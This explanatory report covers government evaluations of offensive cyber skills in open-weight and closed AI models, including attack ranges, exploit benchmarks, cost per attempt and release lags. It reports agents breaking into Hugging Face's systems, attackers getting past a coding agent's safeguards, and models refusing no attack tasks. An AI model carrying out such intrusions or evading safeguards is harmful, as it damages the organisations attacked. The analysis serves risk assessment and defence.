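The developer of a closed model can block requests, ban users or withdraw the model. The delay that matters most for security therefore ends when an open-weight model reaches the same level of capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated this delay with two kinds of test.

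The first consisted of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw or analysing an unfamiliar program. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need:

- 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security
- 25 for people with about one to three years' experience in security
- 19 for people with three to ten years' experience
- 8 for experts with more than ten years' experience

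Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI recorded how many steps it completed.

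For each open-weight model, AISI then looked for the closed model with the most similar results and compared the release dates.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
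| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | More than 7 months |

AISI based its overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap on the results of Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time. In unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months. The two estimates overlap, so the gap may have narrowed by less than the headline figures suggest. AISI also considers results from its cyber ranges weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. A model may stall on a range because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

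Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro. Low prices make reliability less important. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. In a real network, however, the first failures might alert the defenders. AISI's ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

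### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests. In one, a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

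The other test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in writing exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, while the best American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models reached the most serious outcome, running any code they chose, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 never reached it.

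When Moonshot launched the improved K3.1 Pro in late October, it said it had deliberately weakened the model's hacking skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears about AI-powered attacks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company reduced the hacking data before releasing the weights in November.

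The model was still good at attacking networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, found the two models about equal on three new ranges with stronger security than "The Last Ones". Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
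| Small company network with basic protections, model starts inside | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| Harder version, model starts outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10, though average progress was similar |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

There were too few attempts to prove that the models are equal. If Mythos 5's true success rate on the first range were 40%, it would still have about a one-in-six chance of succeeding no more than twice in ten attempts. AISI also did not test how well K3.1 Pro writes exploits, the skill on which K3 had been furthest behind.

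AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison. It tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it to customers, and the model refused none of the tasks. Moonshot may have cut too little data to make a difference, or the model might have been even stronger without the cut.

K3.1 Pro arrived about four and a half months after Mythos 5, within the range AISI estimated in July. AISI had warned then that it was not predicting whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in April, closed models would have reached its level in November at their earlier pace, and open-weight models, trailing by another four to seven months, would have reached it between March and June 2027. K3.1 Pro reached that level on network attacks in October 2026. Mythos Preview's sudden jump therefore gave defenders much less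 extra time than the earlier trend implied.

### Why the tests give different lags

In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Stewart cautions that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

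Epoch AI's estimate is longer than the four and a half months between Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro, partly because Epoch AI used a different model and counted back from October, while AISI compares release dates. K3.1 Pro was released on the same day as Stewart's summary.

The choice of skill makes a larger difference. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", and K3 did it a little over three months later. On ExploitBench's most serious outcome, K3 had not matched any of the leaders' 20 successes, so the lag was still unknown. An attacker who wanted to enter a poorly protected company network may therefore have waited about three months for an open-weight model, while one who needed a new browser exploit had to wait longer.

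The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Counting a single success gives a shorter lag than requiring the same success rate. A single success is the better warning for defenders, since an attacker may need to succeed only once, but matching success rates is a fairer comparison of the models.

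Finally, AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Criminals or intelligence services with the weights could also train a model further for attacks, so the lag to the best modified version may be shorter than the lag to the version AISI tested.

### When a delay ends for good

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours of receiving a government letter, but K3.1 Pro can't be withdrawn this way because anyone can run a copy on private computers that no developer monitors. Moonshot published K3's weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed notes, but a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models reportedly does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

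Withholding a stronger model can still delay the next level of capability, but the level already published stays available. The table shows when each group could first use a model with roughly the network-attack skills of Mythos Preview.

| Who | Model | Date in 2026 | Wait since 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners | Mythos Preview | 7 April | None |
| The public, with safeguards | GPT-5.5, slightly weaker | April | Less than a month |
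| The public, with stronger safeguards | Fable 5, slightly stronger | 9 June | 2 months |
| Moonshot's customers, with no effective safeguards | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Late October | 6.5 months |
| Anyone with enough chips, permanently | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | November | 7 to 8 months |

If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without safeguards in April, attackers could have used it immediately. Instead, they waited about six and a half months for K3.1 Pro. Restricted access accounts for the first two months of that delay, and safeguards on the public models account for the rest. Six and a half months is an upper limit, because some attackers may have got around the safeguards. In 2025, before Mythos, a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them despite the company's protections.

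The delay is smaller when compared with an April release that had safeguards as good as Fable 5's. Ordinary customers would have had the model two months earlier, and attackers would have gained much less. But Anthropic held the model back until those safeguards were ready, so it may have needed the two months to develop them.

### What defenders did with the time

A delay protects people only if somebody uses it to repair software. Project Glasswing's partners began finding flaws immediately. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models such as Mythos Preview had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI later reported Anthropic's claim that Glasswing had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws.

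The increase does not show how much of this work required a withheld model. Partners were also searching harder, with a large budget, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. In general, its main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious. Both help because human reviewers have limited time.

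After someone finds a flaw, the maintainers have to confirm it and write a fix, and then millions of users have to install it. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on a web browser from fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. For those users, a published fix briefly increases the danger. Finding flaws faster therefore helps only as far as the rest of the process keeps up, and Clyde & Co note that many organisations already have old systems and a backlog of updates.

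Defenders outside Glasswing could not get the full benefit even after June, because Fable 5's safeguards restricted some cybersecurity tasks, including the search for flaws. Open-weight models have no such restriction, and Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Critics quoted by The Next Web consider this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The criticism is strongest for organisations that only install other people's fixes, because a better tool for finding flaws does not help them install updates faster.

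Much of the useful preparation did not require access to an advanced model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates and default passwords. Any organisation could have fixed those during the delay.

Harm is harder to measure than flaws. In early October, Stewart linked to Epoch AI data showing that the number of cyber incidents had stayed flat since Fable 5's release. This is mildly reassuring about releasing a strong model with safeguards. It is weak evidence of whether defenders used their time well, because no open-weight model matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests until K3.1 Pro, and incidents might have stayed flat because most attackers were still waiting for one.

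A rush of critical flaws, which some commentators called "Black October", came later that month. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Emergency responders were under strain, which Lambert reads as a sign that the system was working, since people were being brought in to make repairs. The rush came before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, so they cannot have caused it. Incident data from November onwards will better show whether the repairs came in time.

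AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke into the well-secured network in every completed run. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete the same range. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one will match GPT-6 Astra's skills between January and April 2027. AISI says only that open-weight models will likely match today's best closed models during 2027.
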